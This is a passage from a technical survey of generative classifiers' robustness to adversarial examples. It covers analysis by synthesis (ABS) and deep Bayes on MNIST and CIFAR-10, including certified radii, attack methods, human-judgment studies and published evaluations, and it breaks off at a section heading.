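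*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains how a model can assign such high likelihoods to images of house numbers yet never generate one. A region can have high probability density but contain very little probability if it is small enough. For instance, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, is densest at its centre, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of roughly e¹⁵³⁶.

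That suggests using a typicality test, which flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. However, *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) points out that some unfamiliar images pass such tests. Other remedies correct for the image's simplicity, either by subtracting a score based on its compressed size or by taking the ratio of its likelihoods under two models, one of which captures only general background statistics.

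These corrections can be fragile. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), one version of the likelihood-ratio test separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an area under the ROC curve of 0.947, but this fell to 0.312, worse than guessing, when the SVHN images were 1.8 times as bright. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), Kim proposed disturbing each input before scoring it, more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images. This lowered the relative likelihood of unfamiliar images and restored the expected order on standard benchmarks without retraining the model.

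Reconstruction error can have a similar blind spot. When Qin and colleagues altered the contrast of MNIST digits, a convolutional network that reconstructed images without using the predicted class made undetected mistakes on 49% of them. The capsule network mislabelled more of these digits, 92%, but its detector caught every mistake.

A generative classifier depends less on the absolute likelihood because it compares the same image's scores under different classes. If being plain raises an image's score equally for every class, the predicted class does not change.

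## Analysis by synthesis: one autoencoder for each class

Schott and colleagues built ABS without the ordinary classifier that a projection defence relies on. They argue that if images contain some natural noise, there will almost always be a noise pattern that fools such a classifier, and that the right input can make the projection produce this pattern. ABS instead compares how well ten generative models, one for each digit, account for the image.

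The idea came from the feedback connections between visual areas of the human brain, whose role is still largely unclear. They may check whether an interpretation fits what the eye receives. If a network mistakes a slightly altered picture of a cat for a bus, a generative model of buses should show that the picture has no bus features. A 2017 system by Wang and colleagues also used one generator per class, but its purpose was to detect unfamiliar images, and it classified by reconstruction error alone.

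### From ten models to one label

An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. ABS learns p(x|y), which measures how likely the image is among images of class y. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Here p(y) is the share of all images that belong to class y. The denominator p(x) is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is most probable.

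Suppose the model of 3s gives an image a density of 0.002, the model of 8s gives it 0.0005, and the other models give it a density near zero. If 3s and 8s are equally common, the image is a 3 with probability 80%. If 8s are nine times as common as 3s, it is an 8 with probability 69%. MNIST contains similar numbers of each digit, so ABS can leave out the class prior p(y) and pick the class with the highest p(x|y).

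ABS reaches 99% accuracy on MNIST, although classifiers of this kind have a reputation for low accuracy because they are not trained to tell classes apart.

### Training

Schott and colleagues sort the training images by digit and train one VAE on each group of about 6,000 images. The VAE for 3s is trained without any 8s, so it learns only what helps it reconstruct 3s. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, can use any pattern that separates 3s from 8s in the training data, including patterns that people don't notice.

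Each latent code has eight numbers, a length chosen by tuning the model for 99% accuracy. The encoder and decoder each have four convolutional layers, and the decoder's last layer keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The KL penalty on the codes starts training at ten times its normal weight and falls to normal over 50 epochs.

### Scoring an image

ABS uses the encoders only during training, because an attacker could make them return bad codes. At test time, it searches for the best code in each class instead. The score of class y is

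$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{\lVert G_y(z) - x\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(z, \sigma_q^2 I)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) \right] + C$$

where G_y is the decoder for class y, σ is the standard deviation of the decoder's Gaussian, and σ_q is the fixed width of the distribution around each code. The constant C is the same for every class. This score approximates the ELBO. The true ELBO averages the reconstruction term over codes near z, whereas the score uses only z itself.

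The KL term simplifies, because each coordinate of the code contributes half its square plus an amount that depends only on σ_q. Moving those fixed amounts into the constant gives

$$\ell_y(x) = -\min_z \left[ \frac{\lVert G_y(z) - x\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lVert z\rVert_2^2}{2} \right] + C'$$

The classifier scores each class by adding the pixel error to a penalty for an unusual code, then picks the class with the lowest score.

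The penalty can decide the label. Suppose σ is 0.5, which makes the first term twice the squared pixel distance. The VAE for 3s reconstructs an image with a squared error of 16, using a code with ‖z‖² = 8, the average for eight-number codes drawn from the prior. Its two terms add up to 32 + 4 = 36. The VAE for 8s has a squared error of only 15, but it uses a very unusual code with ‖z‖² = 30, so its total is 30 + 15 = 45. ABS labels the image a 3, even though the VAE for 8s reconstructed it more closely.

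The search for the best code has local minima, so ABS combines random sampling with gradient descent:

1. Draw 8,000 random codes for each class and compute the score that each one gives.
2. Keep the best code in each class.
3. Improve that code with 50 gradient steps, leaving the decoder's weights fixed.
4. Compare the ten resulting scores.

An earlier version of the paper used 10,000 codes and 20 steps. In eight dimensions, 8,000 points are not many, since a grid with three values per coordinate already has 6,561. The random codes can therefore locate a promising region, but gradient steps are needed to find the best point in it. Defense-GAN instead runs gradient descent from every random start without first checking which are promising.

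For ten classes, the procedure takes 80,000 generated images and 500 gradient steps per input. The random images don't depend on the input, so a defender could generate them once and reuse them.

### Confidence on unfamiliar images

The usual way to turn the scores into probabilities is a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. But a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If an image of television static has a loss of 5,000 under the VAE for 1s and 5,100 under each of the others, a softmax classifies it as a 1 with near certainty, even though all ten VAEs reconstruct it badly.

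Schott and colleagues avoid this by adding an offset η to every class:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \big(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\big)}$$

where α rescales the scores. Far from the training data, all the exponentials are tiny compared with η, so each of the ten classes gets a probability close to 10%.

They chose η to give a median confidence of 90%. If the exponentials of the other classes are negligible, a confidence of 90% means the winning class's exponential is 80η, since (80 + 1)/(80 + 10) = 0.9. If that exponential equals η, the confidence falls to 2/11, or 18%.

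The offset adds the same amount to every class's score, so it never changes the predicted class. It therefore doesn't affect robust accuracy, which depends only on labels.

### Binary ABS

A second version, Binary ABS, uses the same trained VAEs and adds two steps at test time. The first step rounds each pixel to 0 if its value is at most 0.5 and to 1 otherwise, which undoes most small changes to MNIST images.

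With rounding alone, accuracy on clean images would fall slightly below 99%. The second step recovers the lost accuracy by multiplying each class's score by its own constant before the softmax. Schott and colleagues found these constants with a search that maximised accuracy on the training images. All ten lie between 0.96 and 1.06, so the correction is small, but it makes Binary ABS slightly less purely generative because the constants are fitted to separate the classes.

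### A lower bound on robustness

A small change to an image changes its distance to a generated image only slightly, so we can calculate how much an attacker must alter the image before ABS changes its label.

Let x be a correctly classified image and z\* the best code for its true class y. Let a be the distance from x to the reconstruction G_y(z\*), and d the distance from x to the nearest image that any of the other nine decoders can produce. The attacker adds a change δ whose L2 length is ε.

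The code z\* is still available after the attack, and its image is now at most a + ε away. The cost of the true class is therefore at most

$$\frac{(a+\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lVert z^*\rVert_2^2}{2}$$

A better code may exist for the changed image, but that would only lower the cost further.

Every image from a wrong class is still at least d − ε away, as long as ε is smaller than d. The penalty on its code can't be negative. The cost of each wrong class is therefore at least

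$$\frac{(d-\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The label cannot change while the first expression is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 2σ² and cancelling ε² gives

$$a^2 + 2a\varepsilon + \sigma^2\lVert z^*\rVert_2^2 \;<\; d^2 - 2d\varepsilon$$

and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon \;<\; \frac{d-a}{2} \;-\; \frac{\sigma^2\lVert z^*\rVert_2^2}{2(d+a)}$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the bound guarantees nothing for that image.

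If a = 4 and d = 7, the first term is 1.5. An attacker who moves the input that far could increase its distance from the true class's reconstruction from 4 to 5.5 and reduce its distance from the wrong class's image from 7 to 5.5, which is a tie. With σ = 0.5 and ‖z\*‖² = 8, the second term is 2/22, or about 0.09. Subtracting this gives a radius of 1.41. The second term is needed because the true class's score includes a penalty for its code, while the bound allows the wrong class a code with no penalty.

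This is a case of a more general method. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to get a safe radius from any classifier by dividing the winning score's lead by a limit on how fast that lead can change as the input changes. For an ordinary network, the simplest limit is the product of the layers' limits, which is usually huge and so gives a tiny radius. Distances don't have this problem because they never change faster than the input does, so the lead d − a shrinks by at most 2ε.

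### The calculated radii

On the MNIST test set, Schott and colleagues report a mean L2 radius of 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS (both ±0.005). A change of length 0.690 could alter one pixel by 0.69 or all 784 pixels by about 0.025. Schott and colleagues compare their results with the mean of 0.48 that Hein and Andriushchenko guaranteed in 2017 for a network with 99% accuracy.

The figure for Binary ABS is harder to interpret. The derivation applies to the image that the VAEs receive, which in Binary ABS is the rounded one. Rounding can enlarge a change. For example, moving a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the rounded pixel by 1, fifty times as much. A radius that is safe for the rounded image may therefore not be safe for the original, and the derivation in the paper's appendix has no step for rounding or for the class constants.

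The paper also gives a median L-infinity radius of 0.06. The argument is similar but works pixel by pixel, and the final equation has to be solved numerically. One of the printed formulas looks wrong. If the reconstruction is off by r at some pixel, an attacker who can change that pixel by ε can raise its squared error by 2ε|r| + ε². This should lower the true class's score, but the printed lower bound adds a positive amount to it. If the calculation followed the formula as printed, 0.06 is too large.

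### Why the bound may be too low

The L2 bound assumes that the input moves directly away from the true reconstruction and directly towards the wrong image. One change can do both only if the input lies on the straight line between them. If the directions from the input to the two images are at right angles, then with a = 4 and d = 7 the images are √65 ≈ 8.1 apart. Ignoring the penalties, the boundary between them is then 33/(2 × 8.1) ≈ 2.0 from the input, rather than 1.5. Schott and colleagues mention that using a single change for both classes might give a tighter bound.

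In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) measured how much this matters for a simpler classifier, which stores a set of learned images, called prototypes, and gives each input the label of the nearest one. The same half-difference bound, (d − a)/2, applies. For a classifier with 4,000 prototypes on MNIST, this bound gave a mean L2 radius of 0.39. Requiring the same change to the input for both distances raised the mean to 1.86, and the exact mean was 1.99.

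The looser bound can understate a classifier's robustness. For an earlier prototype classifier, the half-difference bound guaranteed a robust accuracy of 34.4% for changes of up to 1.58 in L2. Voráček and Hein calculated the exact figure for the same classifier and got 67.1%. The gap for ABS may be larger or smaller, since its decoders produce a continuous range of images rather than a fixed list. Attacks on ABS needed a median change of 2.3, so its true robustness could be well above 0.690.

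### Why it is an estimate and not a certificate

The radius can also be too large. The formula needs the distance to the nearest image of any wrong class, but the search returns only the nearest one it found, and a closer one may exist. If the nearest wrong-class image in the example is 5 away but the search stops at one 7 away, the first term is 1.5 instead of 0.5. A poor search in the true class doesn't cause this error, because any code for that class gives a valid upper bound on its loss, and a bad code only makes the radius smaller.

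ABS also has to search again when it receives the attacked image. The derivation assumes that this search will find a code at least as good as the old code z\*, but ABS doesn't have access to z\*. It starts from random codes and takes 50 steps. If it ends at a worse code for the true class, it may choose the wrong label inside the calculated radius. Brau and colleagues require a certificate to be a radius that a program can compute for the deployed model and within which the label cannot change. The radius for ABS would meet that standard only if the search were perfect.

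The search is easier here than in most generators because the codes are short, and Duman Keles and Hegde proved a worst-case running time that is exponential in code length. But 50 steps from one starting point may still not be enough. Lei and colleagues note that inverting a generator on a single MNIST image can take several minutes and multiple restarts.

Schott and colleagues repeated the optimisation ten times with different random seeds and reported an error of ±0.005. This close agreement shows that the outcome depends little on the random starts, but it doesn't rule out that all ten runs missed the same nearby images.

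*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) bounds the error in the radius for a different generative classifier, which describes each class by a Gaussian with parameters estimated from samples. The bound limits how far the radius can be from the one that the true parameters would give. That error comes from limited data, but a similar result for ABS would have to bound the error of a non-convex search.

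A defender could get a real certificate by dropping the gradient steps. If ABS used only the same 8,000 stored codes per class for every input, it would be a prototype classifier with 80,000 prototypes, each with a fixed penalty. A computer can check 80,000 distances exactly, so d would be a true minimum and the radius would be guaranteed. But the reconstructions would be coarser, which might reduce both accuracy and the radius.

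## How robust analysis by synthesis is on MNIST

The calculated radius for ABS is a lower bound on its robustness, provided the searches succeed, and attacks give an upper bound. To get the lowest upper bound they could, Schott and colleagues ran a wide range of attacks on ABS, Binary ABS and four other classifiers. For each image, they kept the smallest adversarial change that any attack found.

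The other four classifiers were:

- An ordinary convolutional network.
- A binarised network with the same architecture, which rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 in both training and testing. It shows how much rounding achieves without any generative model.
- A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the closest training image.
- The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues released, adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3.

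### The attacks

Some of the attacks follow the classifier's gradient. ABS classifies an image using a search instead of a simple forward pass, so Schott and colleagues estimated its gradient numerically by changing one pixel slightly, classifying the image again, and repeating this for every pixel. In transfer attacks, they computed a change to the image on a substitute network and then looked for the smallest multiple of that change that fooled the target.

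Other attacks use only the predicted label, so masked gradients cannot affect them. The boundary attack starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Schott and colleagues also invented the pointwise attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible:

1. Turn random pixels black or white until the model mislabels the image.
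2. Go through the changed pixels and restore each one to its original value if the label stays wrong without it.
3. Repeat step 2 until no pixel can go back.

At the end, undoing any one of the remaining pixel changes would make the attack fail, but a different, smaller set of changes might also work. Schott and colleagues therefore ran the attack ten times.

They designed the latent descent attack specifically for ABS:

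1. Find the wrong class whose VAE explains the current image best, and generate that VAE's reconstruction x̃.
2. Move the image 1% of the way towards it, from x to 0.99x + 0.01x̃.
3. Repeat until ABS changes its label.
4. Search within the last step for the exact point where the label changed, then search between that image and the original for a smaller change that still works.

If x̃ stays the same throughout, 69 steps cover half the distance to it.

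For the classifiers that round their input, Schott and colleagues also reduced each successful change by setting every pixel either back to its original value or to the rounding threshold of 0.5, since a change that stops short of the threshold doesn't affect the rounded input.

### The results

Each cell shows the median adversarial distance, followed by the robust accuracy at the limit in the column heading. The distance counts as 0 if the model mislabels the image without any attack, and as infinite if the attack fails.

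| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L2 (limit 1.5) | L-infinity (limit 0.3) | L0 (limit 12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Binarised network | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |
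| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |

ABS is much more robust than the other models to L2 attacks, and both versions of ABS are much more robust to L0 attacks. The network of Mądry and colleagues is less robust than nearest neighbour to L2 attacks and less robust than the ordinary network to L0 attacks.

Plain ABS keeps only 8% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, partly because the L-infinity limit allows much larger changes than the L2 limit. An L2 change of 1.5, spread evenly across the image, alters each pixel by only about 0.05. ABS scores images by squared L2 distance, so many moderate changes add up.

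Binary ABS does far better in L-infinity, mostly because of rounding. Rounding alone takes an ordinary network from 0% to 64%, and replacing that network with the ten VAEs adds another 13 points. Rounding protects fully black and white pixels at this limit, so successful attacks must change the grey pixels at the edges of strokes.

In L2, rounding hurts because it can enlarge a small change. Accuracy falls from 80% for ABS to 39% for Binary ABS.

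The L2 and L0 results for Binary ABS are hard to reconcile. Flipping a fully black or white pixel means changing it by 0.5, so a perturbation with the median L2 size of 1.3 can flip at most six such pixels. Yet the L0 attacks needed a median of 36 pixels. Perhaps the L2 attacks flip dozens of grey pixels that are already close to the 0.5 threshold. If they don't, the pointwise attack is missing much smaller sets of pixels, and 36 is an overestimate of how many must change.

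### How the limit can reverse a ranking

At an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the network of Mądry and colleagues has higher accuracy than Binary ABS (88% against 77%), but its median distance is lower (0.34 against 0.44). Schott and colleagues point out that this network was trained for a limit of 0.3, and that a limit of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS. At 0.4, Binary ABS is far ahead. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) lists 7% for the adversarially trained network and 60% for Binary ABS, and takes the 60% figure from the original evaluation.

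*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* explains the sudden drop by looking at the network's first layer. Three of its filters mainly compare each pixel with a threshold, 0.3 for two of them and 0.7 for the third. The other filters have very small weights, so training has produced something close to rounding. Raising a black pixel activates the threshold filters only if the increase exceeds 0.3, which helps explain why changing four pixels is enough to fool the network.

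These filters also mask gradients, because a filter's gradient is zero below its threshold. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median L2 distance above 5 for this network. The boundary attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 1.4.

### The missing gradients of ABS

Schott and colleagues warn that ABS might have a similar advantage, because its structure prevents attackers from computing gradients in the usual way. They released the trained model and invited others to attack it.

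They attacked the ordinary network with both true and estimated gradients, which gives a rough idea of how much estimation weakens an attack. Projected gradient descent in L-infinity left 0% accuracy with true gradients and 37% with estimated ones. The difference was smaller for DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary. It left 0% accuracy either way in L-infinity, and in L2 it left 18% with true gradients and 30% with estimated ones. Estimation could easily be less accurate for ABS, where each estimate takes at least 784 extra classifications and the search may end at a slightly different code each time.

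An attacker doesn't have to estimate the gradient, though. Suppose the search finds the best code z\* for class y exactly. A small change to the image then affects the score only through the pixel error, and the effect of the shift in z\* itself cancels out to first order. The gradient of the score is therefore

$$\nabla_x \ell_y(x) = \frac{G_y(z^*) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

To favour a wrong class c over the true class y, the attacker should raise the difference between their scores, whose gradient is

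$$\nabla_x \big(\ell_c(x) - \ell_y(x)\big) = \frac{G_c(z_c^*) - G_y(z_y^*)}{\sigma^2}$$

This is the direction from the true class's reconstruction to the wrong class's. Latent descent moves from x towards the wrong class's reconstruction, which is the same direction only if the true class reconstructs x perfectly. That may be why latent descent was a weaker attack on ABS than DeepFool with estimated gradients, needing a median L2 change of 2.7 rather than 2.4. The median for all the attacks combined was 2.3, and following the full gradient might lower it further. For Binary ABS, the attacker would also have to get past the rounding, for example with BPDA.

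### Resisting several distances at once

Neither version of ABS does well under all three distances. The lowest accuracy in the table is 8% for plain ABS and 39% for Binary ABS. An attacker who can choose the distance for each image can reduce accuracy to those levels or lower.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* gives an example in which no classifier can resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals y, and many noisy weak features average only ηy, where η is small. An L-infinity attacker who can change every feature by 2η can make all the weak features look like those of the other class, while barely affecting the strong one. An L1 attacker can only make a limited total change, but can use all of it to flip the strong feature.

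An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could be a +1 after the L-infinity attack or a −1 after the L1 attack. The two cases are identical, so a classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong, and its average accuracy against the two attacks cannot exceed 50%. Real digits need not behave like this, but the experiments on MNIST also showed a trade-off.

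In those experiments, networks each trained against one kind of change kept 91% accuracy for L-infinity (limit 0.3), 72% for L2 (limit 2) and 79% for L1 (limit 10). Two other networks were trained against all three kinds, one using only the most damaging change to each image and the other using all three changes. They kept 52% and 50% accuracy, respectively, when the attacker could choose among the three kinds. Both had learned threshold filters that masked their L1 and L2 gradients.

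*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) improved on this by combining the three attacks into one. At each step, the combined attack computes an L-infinity, an L2 and an L1 update and keeps whichever raises the loss most. A network trained against it kept 58.4% accuracy under all attacks together, at the same three limits, and 98.3% on clean images. The paper also repeated the two earlier training strategies, which reached only 42% and 35%, and found that the outcome depended heavily on the training settings.

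They compare their 58.4% for adversarial training with 39% for Binary ABS and 8% for ABS, but they copied the ABS figures from Schott and colleagues instead of attacking those models again. Schott and colleagues used limits of 1.5 in L2 instead of 2, and 12 changed pixels instead of an L1 distance of 10. The easier L2 limit favours ABS, so adversarial training probably does lead when the attacker can choose any of the three distances. Plain ABS trails only because of the L-infinity attacks. Without them, its accuracy would be at most 78%. It was also trained without choosing distances in advance.

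### Do the successful attacks look ambiguous?

Schott and colleagues would call MNIST solved only if a model reached 99% accuracy and its adversarial examples were both far from the original images and beginning to look as though they could belong to either class, since relabeling such an ambiguous image is hardly a mistake.

"Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST" shows the smallest L2 changes found that fooled each model on randomly chosen digits. The changes that fooled the ordinary and binarised networks were almost invisible. Those for the network of Mądry and colleagues were clearly visible but made little sense as digits, while those for ABS often looked like something between the original digit and the new one. These descriptions are the researchers' own judgement, and they did not study how other people would label the images.

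They also tested confidence on noise by adjusting random pixels until the model gave a chosen digit a probability of at least 90%. The ordinary network and that of Mądry and colleagues reached this level on unrecognisable images, whereas ABS was never this confident far from the training data. The offset that ABS adds to every class's score does not explain the difference by itself, since adding it to ordinary networks brought no improvement.

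Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, independently tested nine MNIST models, including ABS, against human judgments. For each pair of models, they started from noise and adjusted the image until one model confidently detected, say, a 7 but not a 3, while the other detected a 3 but not a 7. At least one model must then be wrong, and people can judge which.

Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits. Over the whole set, ABS predicted their ratings best. When ABS was paired with an ordinary classifier, the resulting image was almost always recognisable as the digit ABS had chosen. Pairing two ordinary classifiers usually produced meaningless patterns. Golan and colleagues also trained ten separate networks, one per digit, and found that having a network for each class did not explain the result.

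ABS still predicted each person's ratings less well than the other participants' average ratings did, and on the ordinary digits it matched people less closely than the standard classifiers did. A much simpler generative model came second overall. It places a small Gaussian around every training image and sums the Gaussians within each class. Part of the advantage on MNIST may therefore come from comparing images with whole digits, which doesn't require a VAE.

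### When the correct label changes

Robust accuracy assumes that a change within the limit doesn't change the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes that break this assumption. They took a digit and searched the training set for the closest image of a different class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes in size. They then copied from that image to the digit only the groups of pixels that seemed to matter. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

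Forty people judged the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. This happened for 55 of 100 digits, with a median of 25 changed pixels. The L-infinity version blended each digit towards a digit of another class and succeeded on 21 of 100 digits at a limit of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand at the 0.4 limit, 88% changed label.

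The table shows how often each model agreed with people on images whose label had changed. Each percentage comes from only a few dozen images.

| Change | Ordinary network | Mądry and colleagues | Binary ABS | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, median 25 pixels | 80% | 56% | 47% | 58% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% | 18% |

Binary ABS, which has 60% robust accuracy at 0.4, agreed with people on only 8% of these images. It kept the original label when the digit had become a different one, which counts as a success under the usual measure.

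Tramèr and colleagues found that Binary ABS kept its original label on 63% of digits under the pointwise attack with 25 pixels, and ABS on 43%, in line with their median L0 distances of 36 and 22 pixels. But changing 25 pixels is often enough to turn one digit into another, so a median of 36 is not clearly better than one of 22. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) makes the same argument against another defence, which claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, a result the paper calls improbable for any defence.

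ABS thus agreed with people more than other models did on images built from noise, but less than an ordinary network did on real digits with a few decisive pixels changed. This is probably because its score sums errors over the whole image and weights every pixel equally. Noise that resembles no digit has a large error under every class. Erasing the short stroke that distinguishes an 8 from a 3 raises the error under the model of 8s only slightly, even though people then see a different digit.

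## Other VAE classifiers and the difficulty of natural images

ABS must search for a good code in every class before it can label an image. Two other VAE classifiers avoid most of this search by keeping the encoder at test time. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) introduced deep Bayes, which compares likelihoods across classes as ABS does. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Losalka and Black, 2018) gave each class its own region of a single latent space.

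### Deep Bayes

Deep Bayes models the image x, the label y and the latent code z together. Li and colleagues tried four ways of splitting this joint distribution into steps:

| Model | Factorisation | Decoder's input |
|---|---|---|
| GFZ | $p(z)\,p(y \mid z)\,p(x \mid z, y)$ | Code and label |
| GFY | $p(y)\,p(z \mid y)\,p(x \mid z, y)$ | Code and label |
| GBZ | $p(z)\,p(y \mid z)\,p(x \mid z)$ | Code only |
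| GBY | $p(y)\,p(z \mid y)\,p(x \mid z)$ | Code only |

The B in GBZ and GBY stands for bottleneck, because the decoder never receives the label and any information about the class has to pass through the code. ABS has the same structure as GFY. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained three discriminative models from the same parts.

To score a class, deep Bayes draws K = 10 codes from the encoder, which takes both the image and the proposed label as inputs, and computes

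$$\log p(x, y) \;\approx\; \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x, z_k, y)}{q(z_k \mid x, y)}, \qquad z_k \sim q(z \mid x, y)$$

This is importance sampling. The encoder draws codes that are likely to explain the image, and dividing by q corrects for how often it draws them. In GBZ, if the encoder draws a code 100 times as often as the prior would, that code counts for one hundredth as much. Ten codes per class take far less computation than the 8,000 codes and 50 gradient steps of ABS. The whole calculation is also differentiable, so an attacker can follow its gradient directly.

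Deep Bayes comes with three detectors, which Li and colleagues set to reject 5% of clean training images:

- Marginal detection rejects an image if −log p(x) is too high, meaning that the image is unlikely under every class.
- Logit detection rejects an image if −log p(x, y) is too high for the predicted label y. If an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, the image should be an unusually unlikely dog.
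- Divergence detection compares the predicted probabilities with the average prediction for that class in training, usually by KL divergence. If images labelled 3 normally get a probability of 99%, a prediction of 55% for 3 and 45% for 8 stands out.

### What deep Bayes appeared to withstand

On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, GFZ and GFY classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. Li and colleagues therefore tested the four models on MNIST and on the easier task of telling CIFAR-10 airplanes from frogs. The table gives accuracy under two white-box L-infinity attacks, which could change each pixel value by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The momentum attack is like projected gradient descent but accumulates gradients from earlier steps.

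| Model | MNIST, projected gradient descent | MNIST, momentum | Airplanes and frogs, projected gradient descent | Airplanes and frogs, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 8% | 9% | 22% | 15% |
| GFY | 6% | 7% | 26% | 16% |
| GBZ | 31% | 5% | 66% | 38% |
| GBY | 9% | 2% | 25% | 14% |

These models did better than the discriminative ones, but their MNIST accuracies are far below the 88% that Mądry and colleagues' network reached at the same limit. GFY's 6% is close to the 8% of plain ABS. Changing the attack cut the MNIST accuracy of GBZ, which had looked like the strongest of the four, from 31% to 5%, so projected gradient descent had missed adversarial examples for at least a quarter of the digits.

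Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking by replacing the true gradient with an estimate in the attack. On MNIST, this raised GBZ's accuracy under attack from 30% to 79%, and attacks through substitute networks also did worse than white-box ones. They concluded that masking was unlikely to explain the robustness. These results show that the gradients carried useful information, but a white-box attack can beat several weaker attacks and still be much weaker than the best possible one.

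KL detection caught over 95% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST, because that attack stops when the top two classes are nearly tied, which leaves the prediction uncertain. But on images of airplanes and frogs, marginal and logit detection failed to catch attacks with visible changes of 0.1 per pixel value. Li and colleagues suspected that squared pixel error was a poor measure for photographs.

For the full CIFAR-10 task, Li and colleagues trained the generative classifier on the output of the ninth convolutional layer of VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network with 93.6% accuracy, instead of the photographs themselves. This brought clean accuracy to about 90%, and the combination resisted L-infinity attacks much better than VGG16 alone. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector lowered the detection rate but left more images correctly classified, so Li and colleagues thought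 it could not defeat both at once.

### An attack on the one term that mattered

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry attacked thirteen published defences, including deep Bayes but not ABS, and circumvented all of them. For deep Bayes, they attacked the most robust version, GBZ with KL detection.

In the original results, attacks with a limit of 0.5 on MNIST did not reduce accuracy to 0%, which suggested that the attacks were too weak, since a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any digit into a uniform grey square. Tramèr and his co-authors first tried random noise with thousands of restarts, and MNIST accuracy fell below 50%. The noise itself mattered little, because with only ten random codes per class, the scores varied so much that the model mislabelled an unchanged test image 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% failure rate, someone who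 submits the same image 14 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one wrong label. Drawing more codes fixes this but slows the classifier down.

They then looked for adversarial examples that would work reliably. GBZ adds up four terms for each class:

- how well the decoder reconstructs the image;
- how well a second decoder recovers the proposed label from the code;
- how likely the code is under the prior;
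- how likely it is under the encoder.

Only the label term differed much between the classes. This makes sense for GBZ, because its image decoder never receives the label and can reconstruct an image about equally well whichever class the encoder was given. In practice, GBZ worked much like an ordinary classifier that predicts the label from the latent code, and its generative terms had little effect on the decision.

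The next attack dropped the other three terms and used ordinary projected gradient descent on the label term alone, averaged over 100 codes instead of 10. It cut accuracy below 5% on both datasets, with perturbation limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The earlier attacks had tried to optimise all four terms together, which is harder. Although the new attack was not designed to evade the detector, KL detection caught only 20% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images.

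To evade the detector as well, the attackers used VGG16. They picked a clean photograph x_t from another class and changed the original until the two gave similar features:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert \Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

where Φ is the part of VGG16 that feeds the generative classifier. Everything after that layer, including the detector, receives only the features, and so treats x′ much as it would treat x_t. This attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. A similar one that matched the decoded label scores instead succeeded on 99%, which leaves the 1% accuracy given in the paper's summary.

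On MNIST, each adversarial image worked about 90% of the time. The failures were due to the model's randomness, since the success rate rose to 100% once the attackers fixed the random seed.

The features that made deep Bayes accurate on photographs thus also exposed it to attack. Schott and colleagues had objected that a projection defence still uses a vulnerable classifier as its last step, and deep Bayes on CIFAR-10 has a similar weakness because its first step is a vulnerable network.

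### One latent space with a region for each class

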